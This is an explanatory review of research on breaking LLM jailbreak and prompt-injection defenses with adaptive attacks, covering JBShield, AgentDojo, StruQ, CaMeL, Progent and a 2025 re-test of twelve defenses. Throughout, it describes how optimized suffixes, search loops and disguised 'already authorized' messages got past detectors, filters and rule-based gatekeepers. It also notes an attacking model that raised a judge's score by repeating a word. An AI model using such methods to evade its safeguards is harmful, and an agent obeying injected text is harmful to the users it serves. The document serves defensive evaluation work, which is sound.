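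Blocking a prompt only when both its jailbreak score and its toxic score are high helps the attacker. A prompt can have the highest possible jailbreak score and still pass if its toxic score is just below the threshold.

The JBShield paper reports an adaptive attack that never succeeded on Llama 3. Derya and Sunar say that the paper does not describe the attack's loss function in detail and that no code for the attack was available. They instead designed their own attacks by modifying GCG, and tested each version on 100 HarmBench requests. An attack counted as successful only if it got past the detector and produced a harmful answer.

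| What the attack optimized | Suffixes produced | Success rate among those | Successes per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less refusal | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| A lower toxic score | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Both | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

Derya and Sunar call the combined attack the strongest, but they leave out the requests for which it produced no suffix. When all 100 requests are counted, it did no better than lowering the toxic score alone. Either way, a defense with a reported attack success rate of 0% let through nearly half of the requests. JBShield can also adjust the model's activations when it detects one of its signals, which reduced the combined attack's successes to about 27. Recalibrating the detector with different numbers of examples did not fix the problem.

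### The proposed replacement

Derya and Sunar noticed that their successful prompts had activations unlike those of either harmless or plainly harmful requests. Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), looks for this mismatch. It measures how closely the activations line up with a direction associated with refusal, at three layers and for the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers, f(x), and RTV calculates how unusual they are:

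$$d(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu)}$$

Here μ is the average for a group of known prompts, and Σ describes how the 15 numbers vary, separately and together, within that group. With a single number, d would be its distance from the average in standard deviations. RTV calculates d for a harmless group and a harmful group, and flags the prompt if the smaller distance is too large. A plainly worded harmful request passes, so the model itself has to refuse it.

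RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attacks on JBShield, but at the same setting it also flagged 7% of harmless test prompts. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV themselves, assuming the attacker knew everything about it. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield.

Running this test and reporting its budget was good practice, but the 7% is weak evidence of robustness. Most runs used all 600 steps, and the paper does not report what happens with more. All the experiments used one model. An attacker also has easier options, since RTV missed 42% of ordinary, unadapted PAIR prompts, compared with 23% for JBShield.

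The attack itself may also contain an error. Its objective includes the term

$$\frac{\lambda}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

where d is the distance from the harmless group, λ is a weight and ε a tiny constant. The text says that this term pulls the prompt toward the harmless group. But GCG minimizes its objective, and the way to make this term smaller is to increase d, which makes the prompt easier to detect. This could be a misprint, and the authors had not yet released the code that would settle it. However, of the five values they tried for λ, the smallest worked best, as one would expect if the term were hurting the attack. The same pattern could mean that a correct term simply had too much weight, in which case still smaller values were worth trying.

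### How far these cases generalize

The jailbreak cases can't be used to estimate what share of defenses had faced adaptive attacks in each year, an estimate Tramèr and colleagues could make for image defenses. There are few jailbreak cases, and several are known mainly because someone chose to attack them.

Two broader studies from 2026 describe the field but don't settle that question. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed jailbreak research and found that studies of defenses were far fewer and less varied than studies of attacks. Luo and Han compared 15 defenses under equal query budgets and found that none was best in every situation, though some combinations worked well. They chose five representative attacks based on how well the attacks worked on undefended models, so the comparison shows which defenses stop strong existing attacks, but not how each defense would fare against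 an attack designed for it.

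## How were prompt-injection defenses tested, and what did re-testing find?

In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants an agent (a language model that can use tools such as email or a bank account) to take a specific action, so a program can check whether the attack worked. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released a widely used benchmark for this, AgentDojo, in June 2024.

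### How AgentDojo measures injection

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings: an office workspace, the chat program Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing every user task with every injection task from the same setting gives 629 test cases. For example, the bank's 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks make 144 cases.

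In each case, the agent receives the user's request and starts calling tools. Some of the data it reads, such as the body of an email, contains a placeholder that the benchmark fills with the attacker's text. Afterwards, a short program checks the simulated accounts and counts the attack as successful if the money went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

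AgentDojo reports three scores:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack
- utility under attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted
- targeted attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met

An agent may have a low attack success rate only because it is incompetent. In the first tests, more capable models were often easier to attack, probably because weaker ones tried to follow the injected instructions and failed. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo can also give the agent each injection task as an ordinary request. This is a useful check because an agent that cannot do the task when asked directly will rarely do it for an attacker.

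The main attack is a message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases when it used the right names for the user and the model, and in about half as many when one name was wrong. The best of four simple defenses was a tool filter, which cut the rate to 7.5%. With this filter, the model chooses the tools it needs for the task before reading any outside data and loses access to the rest, so an agent asked to summarize emails can't send any. The filter can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17% of the test cases.

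### From framework to static attack set

Debenedetti and colleagues expected researchers to add new attacks to AgentDojo for each new defense, rather than treat it as a static benchmark. They cited the 2020 case studies (Tramèr co-wrote both these and AgentDojo) for the point that it is easy to build a weak defense that stops a particular attack. In their own tests, repeating the user's request after each tool call worked reasonably well, but they thought an adaptive attack would probably get around it.

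Many designers tested their defenses with the attacks that came with the AgentDojo benchmark. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compared newer defenses and found that most of the headline results came from AgentDojo's fixed attacks or a similar set. Used this way, AgentDojo shows whether a defense stops a few messages that the defense's designers could read in advance.

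In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared new attacks with those supplied with AgentDojo. It tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the most resistant models on AgentDojo. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed the new attacks using a random subset of the workspace tasks, then tried them on the remaining ones. The strongest attack supplied with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

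The team scored the new attacks on tasks it had not used to develop them, so fitting the attacks to the test does not fully explain the result. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system an agent works in.

### Eight defenses and the attacks adapted to them

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) implements eight defenses and matches an attack to each. Most of the attacks are versions of GCG, which here searches for a string that makes the agent begin a call to the attacker's tool. Carlini and Wagner had taken roughly the same approach to detectors of adversarial images in 2017.

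| Defense | How it works | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned detector | A small classifier flags tool results that contain instructions | Alternate between steering the agent and fooling the classifier |
| Language model detector | A language model answers whether a tool result contains an injection | Optimize for the attacker's tool call and a "no" from the detector |
| Perplexity filter | Flags improbable text | Use AutoDAN, which builds more readable strings one token at a time |
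| Warning | The prompt tells the agent to ignore instructions in tool results | Run GCG with the warning in place |
| Delimiters | Marks separate tool results from the rest of the prompt | Run GCG with the marks in place |
| Sandwich | The prompt repeats the user's request after the tool result | Run GCG with the repetition in place |
| Paraphrasing | A model rewords the outside text | Find a string that works, then a second one that makes the paraphraser reproduce the first |
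| Adversarial fine-tuning | Further training on attacks that the agent resisted | Run GCG on the retrained model |

Zhan and colleagues used 100 cases from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark in which the agent receives a single poisoned tool result. In half of the cases, the attacker tries to make the agent take one harmful action. In the other half, the attacker tries to make it fetch private data and then send it out. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defense, and used about 30 minutes of computation on each string. Zhan and colleagues tested all eight defenses on an agent built on Vicuna, and six of them on an agent built on Llama 3. The table shows averages over the defenses, with both kinds of attack weighted equally.

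| Agent | Plain injection, no defense | Plain injection, defended | Adaptive attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 56% | 36% | 79% |
| Llama 3 | 9% | about 4% | 72% |

Every defense let through more than half of the adaptive attacks on both agents. The fine-tuned detector had caught 61% of the plain injections but caught only 1% of the adaptive ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama 3. The perplexity filter had seemed promising in 2023, when attackers struggled to find strings that both worked and read like ordinary text. On Vicuna, standard GCG strings succeeded against the filter 24% of the time and adapted strings 76%, so the earlier difficulty probably came from weak attacks.

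These averages exaggerate how badly the defenses did, because an optimized string also works better when there is no defense. In Zhan and colleagues' small test of Llama 3 on AgentDojo, GCG raised the attack success rate from 6% to 56% without a defense, to 44% against the warning and to 31% against the language model detector. The defenses may still have helped a little, but the test had only 16 cases, so the last three rates represent nine, seven and five successes. The rates were also lower than on InjecAgent, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to AgentDojo's much longer inputs.

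The study leaves out combinations of defenses and does not measure the effect on ordinary use.

### One injected prompt, and an agent that got worse

In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) ask designers to test whether a defense withstands both existing and adaptive attacks, over a wide variety of user tasks and injected tasks. They also ask designers to test whether the model remains as useful as before in ordinary use, across many kinds of work, measured against correct answers.

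StruQ and SecAlign had met neither demand. Both retrain a model to follow the user's instruction and ignore any instructions in the data. Their designers had tested them mainly with one injected prompt, which told the model to print a fixed word. Resisting that prompt is weak evidence that a model would resist an injected request to translate a passage or answer a question.

Jia and colleagues downloaded the released models and tested them on two benchmarks, one with seven language tasks and one with multiple-choice questions. Their score is the model's average performance on the attacker's task, from 0 to 1. The fixed attack combines several well-known tricks, such as telling the model that its first task is finished. Each table cell gives the score for the language tasks first, then the score for the multiple-choice questions.

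| Model | Fixed attack | Ordinary GCG | Adapted GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defense | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

The original papers had reported 0.04 for StruQ and 0 for SecAlign under GCG. Most of the difference appeared when Jia and colleagues varied the tasks, before they adapted the attack. Both defenses mark off instructions and data with special tokens, and delete those tokens if they appear in the data. The adapted attack used the most similar tokens that the filter did not delete. Because GCG is slow, the team ran it on only 50 cases from one benchmark and 25 from the other, but that is enough to rule out the original figures. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) later reported breaking StruQ, MetaSecAlign, Spotlighting, Data Sentinel and MELON.

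The retrained models also performed worse. On the language tasks, the score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and 0.48 with SecAlign, and on the multiple-choice questions it fell from 0.45 to about 0.35 with either. The designers had missed this because they compared each model's answers with those of an older, weaker model, which the defended and undefended versions beat about equally often. When Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with the original, StruQ's answers won 22% of the time and SecAlign's 36%.

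OpenAI's instruction hierarchy trains a model to rank instructions by their source. It preserved the model's usefulness but did not stop the fixed attack. GPT-4o mini, which uses the hierarchy, scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the attacker's tasks when they were injected, and 0.71 and 0.73 when asked to do such tasks directly, so the injected prompts worked about as well as direct requests.

Jia and colleagues also re-tested two detectors and found high error rates despite high scores on the usual summary measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). An AUC of 1.00 means that some threshold would separate attacks from clean data perfectly, but the detector may not use that threshold. Attention Tracker, which measures how much attention the model gives to the user's instruction, had an AUC of 1.00 on the multiple-choice benchmark but missed 69% of the attacks. PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on the language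 tasks but flagged 89% of the clean data there.

On the language tasks Attention Tracker had missed nothing. An adaptive attack that optimized only the text in front of the injected prompt got 66% of cases past it, and 96% when it could also alter the injected instruction. Every one that got past when the attack changed only the text in front also made the model do what the attacker wanted. (The paper's text and its formula disagree about the sign of the detector term, but the attack clearly worked.)

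### More attempts

Repeating CAISI's new attacks also raised their average success rate across five injection tasks, from 57% on one attempt to 80% when the team tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed. The rate reached only 80%, so some attacks must fail nearly every time while others almost always succeed, which can't be seen in the average. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately, since an agent that runs a malicious script does more damage than one that sends a harmless email.

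*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, lets a language model rewrite its attack after seeing each reply instead of repeating the same text. In one of its 21 scenarios, the defending model reviews a paper and the attacker writes the author's rebuttal, which may contain a forged change to the scores. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and keeps a memory of all of them, while the defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones.

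| Defending model | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(Jain, Hartmann and Li's conference abstract gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.) The success rate was still rising at round 15, when the team stopped to save computation.

The columns differ partly because the team revised its scenarios until successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. A separate experiment gives better evidence that learning matters. On three scenarios, an attacker that had 15 attempts and could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. An attacker that also had 15 attempts but no memory of them won none.

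A static set of attacks that broke one model can make another look much safer than it is. Jain, Hartmann and Li saved the inputs from 62 benchmark contests in which the attack succeeded and replayed them. The inputs worked again 67% of the time on the model they had originally broken, but only 12% of the time on the other two models.

Large groups of people find still more successful attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though far more often against some than others. Research tests may also understate how vulnerable real applications are. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested 37 real applications and found them more vulnerable than the ones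 researchers usually build for experiments.

### Rules outside the model

Apart from AgentDojo's tool filter, the defenses so far depend on a model to recognize or resist the injected text. Another group takes the tool filter's approach further, accepting that the model may obey the attacker and using ordinary software to limit what the model can then do. Security engineers have used such controls since the 1970s.

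CaMeL, whose designers include Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, divides the work between two models. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. The other reads the outside data but can't use tools. A program carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks rules before every tool call. Suppose a user asks the agent to send meeting notes to a colleague, and the notes contain an instruction to send them to a stranger. The instruction never reaches the planning model, and a rule can forbid any recipient whose address came from the notes.

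Progent keeps a single model but checks each tool call against a list of permitted calls and arguments. A language model writes this list from the user's request and may extend it as results come in, so an attacker can try to persuade that model to permit more calls.

On AgentDojo, the Progent paper reported that attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The CaMeL paper reported no successful injections within its threat model, but the agent completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without the defense, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

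CaMeL's threat model covers actions, so it excludes injections that only make a summary misleading. Its designers demonstrated two ways to leak information through side effects, such as whether the program stops with an error. In some tasks, the agent's actions must depend on outside text, as when a user asks it to add any meeting requests in the inbox to a calendar. CaMeL then asks the user to approve the action, and the attacker can try to fool the user.

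The results also depend on who writes the defense's rules. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests attacks that tamper with the user's own task. To test CaMeL on their benchmark, the researchers had to write its policies and decide which fields of each tool result to trust. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted both designs to a coding agent that types free-form commands instead of calling named tools, and neither version made the agent measurably safer. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, but a company installing such a defense would also have to adapt it.

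### A protocol for adaptive tests

Narisetty and colleagues point out that nobody had given these defenses the independent adaptive testing that broke the earlier ones. Their protocol assumes an attacker who knows the rules, and calls for four kinds of attack:

- strings optimized against the deployed gatekeeper
- outside data disguised as coming from a trusted source
- messages that trick the user into approving an action
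- probes for leaks through side effects

Testers should report attack success, how much usefulness the agent keeps, how often it asks the user for approval, and the extra computation.

The first test covered much less than this. The team tested Progent on part of AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using one handwritten adaptive attack. The attack presents the malicious action as a routine, already authorized step to try to get the model that writes Progent's rules to permit it. The figures are averages of three runs.

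| Setting | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Narisetty and colleagues write that the defense "held", but the 2019 checklist treats an adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one as a warning sign about the attack. They suggest a likely reason, that the polite wording aimed at the rule-writing model was less effective at getting the agent to act. An attacker would use whichever message worked better. Taking the higher figure in each setting raises the average from 2.6% to 4.8%, which is still only a lower bound on what a better attack could do.

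The workspace results don't show whether Progent helps, because this agent ignored the injections there even without a defense. In Slack, some of the apparent protection may come from the agent getting less done, since the share of user tasks it completed under attack fell from 47.5% to 20.8%. The bank results are more convincing because the standard attack nearly stopped working while the agent completed 31.9% of tasks both with and without Progent.

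Progent's designers had reported similar rates, between about 0.5% and 4.2%, for their own adaptive attacks on GPT-4o. The two tests are mildly encouraging. A gatekeeper with fixed rules is plausibly harder to beat than a detector, because the attacker has to reach the goal through permitted actions or get the rules changed. But the new test used no optimized strings and no attack confined to permitted tools. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security products on this design, name both as the next experiments.

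### Zero leaks in 15,000 attacks

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for a rule outside the model. They put three secret codes in a chatbot's system prompt and had a language model try to extract them, with ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. The attacking model kept its best prompts, rewrote them and tried again.

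Five defenses broke in turn. Screening the user's input lasted 39 rounds, security rules in the system prompt 49, delimiters 84, a stated order of priority 247, and rules at both ends of the prompt 277. After 25 rounds, none of these had given up all the secrets, so a short test would have made them look fairly good. An output filter, which blocks any reply containing a piece of the system prompt, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. The smaller number seems to be the count for each of the two configurations that included the filter.)

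This covers a narrow threat model. The attacker is a user who sends a single message, not a third party whose text the agent reads. The only harm is the disclosure of strings the defender knows in advance. A filter on replies would not stop an agent from forwarding private mail or paying a false bill.

Even within that threat model, a count of zero leaks is almost guaranteed, because the filter blocks replies containing the same kind of match that the scoring program later checks for. The scoring program counts a leak when a reply contains one of the codes, the chatbot's name, or seven consecutive words of the system prompt. If the chatbot spelled out a code with a dash between the characters, the reply would pass the filter and the scoring program would record no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss rewording and encoding, but they present the result as proof that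 the filter works.

The shared method also weakened the attack. The attacker used scores to choose which prompts to develop, but every prompt scored zero against the filter, even if it had produced an encoded secret. This resembles gradient masking, since the search lost the signal it needed whether or not a leak was possible. A better test would let the attacker submit a guess at each secret and would count the correct guesses.

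With the filter removed and all the other defenses combined, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst scored 0.10, and a single secret code is worth 0.30. By the study's own measure, none of these attacks extracted a code either, which fits poorly with the paper's claim that only the filter held.

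## What did the 2025 re-test of twelve language model defenses show?

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, is the closest successor to the 2020 case studies. It re-tests twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and USENIX Security accepted it for its 2026 conference. Fourteen researchers wrote it, including first author Milad Nasr of OpenAI and two co-authors of the 2020 paper, Carlini and Tramèr. They got past all twelve defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

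Nasr and colleagues wrote that the testing of language model defenses had become "strictly worse" than the testing of image defenses a decade earlier. Designers typically ran a static attack set, or an optimizer with little computing power that was not adapted to the defense. The comparison is a little harsh, since almost nobody tested image defenses with adaptive attacks in 2017, and several designers of language model defenses at least tried one. But image researchers soon had PGD, an attack that takes little computing power and usually works, and nothing equally reliable exists for text.

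### Access, computing power and a common loop

In the re-test, Nasr and colleagues consider three levels of attacker access: white-box access, access to the probabilities that the model gives to possible outputs, and access only to what the model finally writes or does. At every level, they assume that the attacker has a large amount of computing power, because they wanted to know whether someone could break each defense, not how much computing power that would take.

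All the attacks in the re-test repeat four steps: propose candidate texts, score them, select the best, and update whatever produces the next batch. Suppose an attacker wants a calendar assistant to email a stranger. The first eight injections fail, but one leads the assistant to consider sending the email before deciding against it. That injection scores higher than the other seven, so the next batch builds on it.

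The attacks fall into four families. People carried out one kind by hand, and the other three were automated.

| Automated attack | How it proposes candidates | Feedback | Budget | Defenses attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | GCG swaps tokens that the gradient suggests | The model's loss | 256,000 queries for 20 tokens | RPO |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model writes them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely | Mainly how probable the wanted output is | 32 sessions of five attempts per case | RPO, circuit breakers, StruQ, Data Sentinel |
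| Search | Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier candidates | The agent's behavior, any detector's score, and a mark from 1 to 10 by a critic model | Up to 800 queries per case | The eight defenses tested on AgentDojo |

GCG's usual settings of 500 steps with 512 queries each give the gradient attack a budget of 256,000 queries, 320 times the search attack's limit. This ratio exaggerates the difference in compute, because a GCG query only scores a string, whereas a search query runs a whole agent and needs another model to write the candidate. Still, sending that many queries to a commercial service unnoticed would be hard, and the result is only 20 tokens long.

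For the reinforcement learning attack, the team gave the attacking model the methods section of each defense's paper. The model then wrote a string, received the response and a score, and tried again, up to five times per session. Against Data Sentinel, its early strings were simple and failed. Midway through training, it found a few that partly worked, then improved quickly. An evaluator who had stopped before that point would have concluded the defense was strong.

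The search attack keeps a pool of past candidates, sorted by length and diversity so that it does not fill up with near-copies. A critic model grades failed attempts too, because if the only feedback were success or failure, the search would be little better than random until the first success. Nasr and colleagues did not tune the search algorithm's settings and doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much.

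In 2020, Carlini, Tramèr and their two co-authors concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated. Five years later, a general-purpose attack loop broke eight defenses with little redesign from one to the next. The loop was adaptive in a looser sense than earlier adaptive attacks, because it mostly learned from each defense's responses instead of starting from an expert's analysis of the design.

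### The twelve defenses

The table compares a weaker test of each defense with the re-test. For seven of the eight defenses tested on AgentDojo, the weaker test is the benchmark's own fixed attack, which Nasr and colleagues ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the other five defenses, the table uses the designers' result.

| Type | Defense | What it does | Weaker test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 28% | 99% |
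| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds an optimized protective text to the prompt | 0% to 6% | Over 90% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | Disrupts harmful answers | 3.8% and 9.8% on two models | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 4% under GCG | Every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Successor to SecAlign, tested with agents | 2% | 96% |
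| Filtering | Protect AI | Detects injections | 15% | 90% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | Detects injections | 26% | 94% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Detects injections | 0% | 71% |
| Filtering | Model Armor | Google's commercial detector | 28% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the data | Almost no missed attacks | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
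| Secret knowledge | MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

MELON runs the agent a second time, asking it only to summarize what its tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an injection. On Llama 3.3, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about this design, because the search happened to find injections that worked only in the first run. When the attacker knew the paper and the code, it looked for such injections deliberately, and the success rate rose to 95%.

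On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time with no defense and 28% with Spotlighting or Model Armor, so those two looked weak even in an easy test. Only PIGuard and MELON reduced its success rate to zero. The summary that attack success rates rose from near zero to over 90% therefore doesn't fit every defense.

AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so a designer who tested only with that attack could have reported a perfect score for a defense that did nothing. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time against the same model with no defense.

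Some defenses did help there. Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard lowered it to 49%. The Spotlighting result contradicts Nasr and colleagues' comment that prompting defenses offer no improvement over an undefended model. But each figure comes from one search on each of 80 cases, and the results varied a lot from run to run. They expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time, which is likely, but they did not test it.

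PIGuard was the most resistant defense on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% with no defense to 39%. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks.

### The contest

More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges combined a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo. Participants typed the text that a tool would return to the agent, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and learned immediately whether they had succeeded. They did not know which defense, if any, was in place. Shorter texts earned more points, and the shortest successful text in each challenge won $200, so people had a reason to keep improving an attack that already worked.

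The search attack and the contest shared 29 scenarios. Search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries, and at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario independently, while the search had one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in about 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. It is fairer to conclude that one automated run was about as good as one strong attacker and much worse than all the participants combined.

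The team also reports what share of all submissions succeeded, which is a poor measure of a defense. On one Slack task, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23.8% against the same model with PromptGuard. A detector is unlikely to have made the agent so much easier to fool. The rate also depends on who submitted and how often they repeated a text that worked. (A few combinations of model and defense show a rate of 0.0%. To fit the claim that people beat every challenge, either fewer than one in 2,000 submissions must have succeeded in those cases, or a challenge must have covered several models.)

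### Four lessons

Nasr and colleagues draw four lessons from these results:

- Small static tests mislead. Designers often build a defense around known attacks, so it may only have learned to recognize those. The defenses that merely reported near-zero rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.
- Automated attacks are effective but unreliable. A defense that falls to one is weak, but a defense that survives may still be weak, and nobody should treat these attacks as a target to train against.
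- People still find attacks that automation misses. Designers should spend time attacking their own defense by hand and make it easy for others to try.
- Models that judge outputs can be fooled. An attacker that optimizes a judge's score may raise the score without achieving anything.

The fourth happened in their own experiments. In one test of StruQ, the attacking model could choose both the word the target had to print and the text around it. It learned to repeat the word many times, since language models tend to continue a repetition, so its high score revealed little about the defense. The team recommends reading successful attacks as well as counting them. AgentDojo's checking programs also made mistakes, and human judges had to settle appeals from participants.

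The advice to rely on human attackers may become outdated soonest. The re-testers limited it to "at this moment in time", and by November 2026 a Google DeepMind team thought that human attackers were close to no longer succeeding against some models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from a large public contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Those were old attacks transferred to new models, so the figure is partly the result of another static test. The team's automated attacker still broke the newest of those Gemini models.

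### Did the re-test follow the 2019 rules?

Most of the attacks seem to have stayed within each defense's stated threat model, as the 2019 guidance requires for an attack to count as breaking a defense. Zou and colleagues had claimed that circuit breakers withstand single-turn attacks even when the attacker has full access to the model, and the re-test's attacks succeeded with less access. The attacks on AgentDojo changed only text that a third party could plausibly control.

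The case of Data Sentinel is less clear. Its designers assume that the attacker does not know the secret key, but the re-test scored attacks partly by how probable the key was in the detector's output, so the attacking model got feedback that depended on the secret. This probably did not matter much, because a real attacker could run a copy of the detector with a made-up key, and the key does not appear in the published example of a successful attack. That attack redefines the user's task so that doing the attacker's task looks like a way of doing the user's. Testing the attacks with fresh keys would have settled whether the feedback mattered.

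The search attack also had access to each detector's confidence score. An attacker can download three of the four detectors and compute the score, but Model Armor is proprietary, so an outsider would need some access to the service. For MELON, 95% is the figure to use under Kerckhoffs' principle, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defense works.

The success rates are not comparable across benchmarks. An attack succeeds on HarmBench if a classifier labels the answer harmful, and on AgentDojo if the agent carries out the attacker's task. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy at a task such as spam detection, which an undefended model also gets wrong some of the time. The figures of 71% for PIGuard and over 80% for Data Sentinel therefore don't show that PIGuard is safer.

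The choice of cases affects the results too. Nasr and colleagues used 80 AgentDojo cases and left out the banking ones, which they considered less realistic. They also skipped CaMeL, the tool filter and other defenses that plan their actions before reading outside data, because the attack could not have succeeded in most of the chosen cases. The team points out that these defenses suit only some tasks, but they are the family with the best reported results, and the re-test did not cover them.

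Reproducing the attacks has been difficult. Kurakin and colleagues, three of whom had co-written the re-test, found that almost none of the published adaptive attackers could be run again on new models, mostly because researchers hold back code and attacking models to prevent misuse. The reason is good, but the practice conflicts with the 2019 advice to release everything. Others have rebuilt the search attack with weaker results. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) measured success rates of 40% and 35% for it on two small open models with no added defense, while the re-test had found 100% on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3. Small models sometimes can't carry out an attacker's task, which may explain part of the gap.

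### Is it enough to make attacks expensive?

One objection to the re-test is that real attackers do not have unlimited computing power, so a defense that an expert can break in a day may still stop most attackers. The blog Computer Architecture Today makes this argument for computer security in general. Builders design houses to keep out petty thieves but not to survive a nuclear attack, and simple attacks persist because advanced ones take a lot of engineering. Designing for weaker attackers is reasonable if a defense takes few resources compared with what an attacker needs to get past it.

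OpenAI took a similar view of its own product in December 2025. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training an attacker with reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent before criminals do. OpenAI does not expect to solve prompt injection completely. It aims to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*.

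Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They write that detectors are easy to deploy, block some unsophisticated attacks and are a useful but limited part of a larger defense. But they argue that partial success is worth less in security than elsewhere in machine learning. A classifier overfitted to familiar photographs still works on those photographs, but attackers will choose inputs unlike those used to develop the defense. Nasr and colleagues object mainly to designers who present a defense against known attacks as robust.

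The re-test's figures also suggest that most of these defenses made attacks only slightly harder. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack needed a median of 13 queries to succeed without a defense, 14 with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. MetaSecAlign, a retrained version of Llama 3.3, had a median of 37, compared with 14 for the original model. These medians leave out failed attacks, so they understate how hard the stronger defenses are to break, but 46 queries are still few enough for an attacker to automate.

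Later results further support the cost argument but also show its limits. Kurakin and colleagues built an attacker from 16 agents that shared notes and could make 320 queries in total. They tried it on 100 scenarios in which the planted instruction asked for a harmless but unrelated action, such as recording someone's blood pressure when the user had asked to book a tutor. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the model resisted, with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker.

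| Defending model | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
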